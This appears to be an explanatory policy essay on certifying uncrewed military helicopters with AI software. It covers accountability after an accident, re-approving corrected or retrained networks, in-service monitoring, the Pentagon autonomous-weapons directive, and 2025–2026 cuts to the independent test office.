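Suppose an uncrewed helicopter chooses a field to land in at dusk, hits a power line and kills a Marine on the ground. The clearance was valid, the helicopter was within its limits, and the data link was down. At least five people or organizations had a part in the decision.

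The certifying official judged the evidence. If the official overlooked a missing test, investigators can identify a specific mistake. But if the evidence met the standards of the time, they may find nothing the official should have done differently.

The official who accepted the risk knowingly exposed people to this kind of hazard, so their signature is the clearest record of responsibility in the file. But it records a decision made before the flight, perhaps based on someone else's poor estimate. The American rules on accepting risk specify who may make that decision, but don't make the signer answerable for each accident that follows.

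Costello and Adams draw on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for the principle that a human is responsible for deciding to delegate authority to a system. A commander who sends the helicopter out in winds above its limit is clearly responsible under this principle, but the principle seems harsh on a commander who obeyed every limit and had no way to know that the software misses power lines at dusk.

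The operator's position is closest to the pilot's, and the Navy already holds MQ-8 operators responsible for operating their helicopters safely. But with the link down, this operator could not see the choice or stop it.

The developer chose the training images and wrote the code, but in the United States it may still escape liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who died in a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A company might struggle to show that the government approved a precise specification for how a neural network recognises a power line.

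American rules are therefore fairly clear about who decides before the flight, but much less clear about who is accountable if everyone follows the rules and the software still makes a bad decision. Costello expected autonomy to upset the existing arrangement because it removes the person who was responsible for the aircraft. Britain comes closer to solving this by making a senior officer, the duty holder, accountable for the risk to life. The US Navy could similarly name one officer in each clearance to be accountable for the software's decisions. That officer would need the power to ground the software, because otherwise they would be blamed for decisions they could not prevent.

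### A corrected line of code

A clearance covers one configuration, so each new version of the software needs a review and regression tests. The work required depends heavily on the kind of change.

Suppose an alarm should sound when the helicopter descends below 200 feet, but a typing mistake set it to 20. An engineer can read the corrected line, trace it to its requirement and list every function that uses the alarm, and most of the old evidence still applies.

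Even so, the correction could cause an accident. If the autopilot climbs whenever the alarm sounds, the helicopter will now climb away from every landing at 200 feet. Testing the alarm alone would not reveal the problem, but an ordinary landing test would. The old version passed that landing test because its alarm sounded so late.

### A retrained network

Suppose the developers add 5,000 pictures of power lines at dusk and retrain the landing network. Nearly all its weights may change, so nobody can identify which part of the network is new.

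A new version of a network can score better on average and still make mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old network missed obstacles in 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses them in 60. The new network may have corrected 80 of the old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If all 40 new mistakes are in images of wire fences in snow, the update has made the helicopter more dangerous for a squadron in Norway. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions image by image and look for a pattern in the new mistakes.

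The old network's flight hours don't automatically count for the new one either. Engineers can replay the recorded images through the new network, but those images cover only the flight paths that resulted from the old network's outputs.

An article in Aerospace America, the magazine of a professional institute for aerospace engineers, points out that a learned model tends to fail in particular conditions rather than at random times, so a failure rate over time doesn't show which conditions it will fail in. For example, if 1% of a fleet's landings are near power lines at dusk and all the failures happen in those landings, an overall rate of one failure in 10,000 landings means a rate of one in 100 near power lines at dusk.

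### A system that learns in service

If 100 helicopters each learn from their own flights, the fleet could have 100 different configurations by the end of the first day. Strictly speaking, none would still match the clearance or the risk acceptance.

Developers can avoid this by freezing the network in flight, as Britain's military regulator advises, then retraining it on the ground with the new data and releasing one tested version to the fleet. This gives up some of the benefit of learning in flight, because a helicopter that encounters a new type of fence won't recognise it until the next release.

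An official could perhaps clear software that learns within narrow bounds. For example, the software might learn how much fuel each engine burns, but never move its estimate more than 5% from the manual's figure. Engineers would then have to show that the helicopter gets home safely at both ends of that range, and that the software can't go outside it. Nobody has an equally simple range for what counts as a safe landing spot.

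### What evidence can engineers reuse?

| Evidence from the old version | One corrected line | Retrained network | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and engines | Still good | Still good | Still good |
| Independent safety monitor | Good if the line isn't part of it | Good if it doesn't rely on the network's output | Same condition as for retraining |
| Tests of the software's decisions | Good where the change has no effect | Needs repeating | Goes out of date with each update |
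| Accident-free flight hours | Mostly good | Weak | Weak |

If engineers have isolated the mission software from the flight controls, a new network may also leave the flight-control evidence intact.

The Pentagon adopted an explicit rule on reusing safety reviews and test results in September 2026, but it applies to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also use test results and clearances from other services. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reissued the memo in November.

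A similar rule for aircraft would avoid much duplicated work on unchanged parts. The difficulty would be deciding which changes are "material", because a programme team in a hurry could describe a retrained network as the same system with better data. It would be safer to treat any change to the weights as material until tests show otherwise.

The number of changes will probably grow as AI writes more of the code. If developers go from two releases a month to ten and the experts can review only three, the backlog will grow by seven releases a month. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 limits the use of automated approval to clear that backlog. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers remain fully accountable for such code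 and must record which models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. If a fault appears, that record should help an official find other code written or tested with the same models or data.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring matters more when nobody is on board, because there is no crew to report a near miss. An uncrewed helicopter may narrowly miss a power line, land normally and leave no sign that anything went wrong. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the aircraft should record, such as every obstacle it detects late.

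Britain requires monitoring in service when developers rely on a safety case instead of a standard. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages real-time monitoring of military AI, but it doesn't have the force of an instruction. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included target identification and surveillance, and some were at an early stage, so the survey provides little evidence about aircraft in particular.

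The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, calls for standard methods of testing military AI and maintaining high-security systems. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous and AI systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

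The Aerospace America article proposes that companies share such records, with a neutral analyst and protection for anyone who reports a failure. Airlines already do this. Sharing would be especially useful for learned software, because one company's helicopters may encounter a condition years before another's do.

### Where the weapons review comes in

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), may require a second approval for an armed autonomous aircraft. This appears to be the latest public edition, and it replaced the 2012 edition on January 25, 2023. It concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Certain weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, according to an official Pentagon article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone,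 2023). Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator generally don't need this review.

A flight clearance and a weapons review can have opposite results. An uncrewed jet might fly reliably and release its missiles cleanly, but have targeting software that confuses ambulances with army trucks. Airworthiness engineers could clear it because the aircraft can carry and release the missiles safely, but the senior reviewers should refuse to field it as an autonomous weapon.

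A jet with excellent targeting software and close human supervision might pass the weapons review and still be unfit to fly if its autopilot miscalculates the jet's balance after a missile leaves one wing.

Some software affects both approvals. If one network identifies vehicles and also chooses how to fly towards them, retraining it could change which targets the aircraft attacks and how close it flies to hills. The airworthiness engineers and the weapons reviewers would both need to know about the new version, and each would need different tests.

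The 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell around September 3, 2026, and yearly reviews are to follow. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Outsiders would struggle to judge any change, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

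The Senate draft would put the review process into law. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows that Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November.

### Independent testing after the 2025 cuts

The Pentagon's operational test office doesn't grant flight clearances, but it can expose weak evidence that a programme would prefer to use, as it did when it rejected the plan to rely on flights by the MQ-25's prototype. Congress created the office in 1983, and the Senate confirms its director, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

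In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, the office's manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well systems survive attack and damage their targets. The manual should influence programmes more than the two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing, which are only advice. The autonomous Huey's trouble with brush and sandbags appeared only in the field exercise, which showed why operational tests matter for this kind of software.

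Six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, as Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the expected savings at $300 million a year.

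The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) disagreed, arguing that the cuts would cost service members' lives. It recalled that Congress had created the test office because the services weren't testing weapons adequately. Former senior officials warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Pentagon could lose independent oversight, though it might field weapons faster. Some who spoke to Defense One thought the quality of second opinions might fall without affecting safety.

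That last view is plausible for flight safety, since the airworthiness offices still have to sign off. It is less convincing for autonomous aircraft, whose safety may depend on decisions that only realistic tests will reveal. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO findings that the office was overseeing 173 programmes by June 2026, down from 265. GAO also warned of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortcomings.

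The Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The same draft would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would probably test quickly and understand the systems well, but it would be judging equipment it wanted to use.

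In August 2026, members of Congress protested that the office had removed its annual reports from public view. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, while critics called the removal part of a wider effort to avoid scrutiny. The official's concern is reasonable for details of how to defeat a weapon, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finding such as the one about the MQ-25's prototype, which reveals little to an enemy and would help engineers on other programmes avoid the same mistake.
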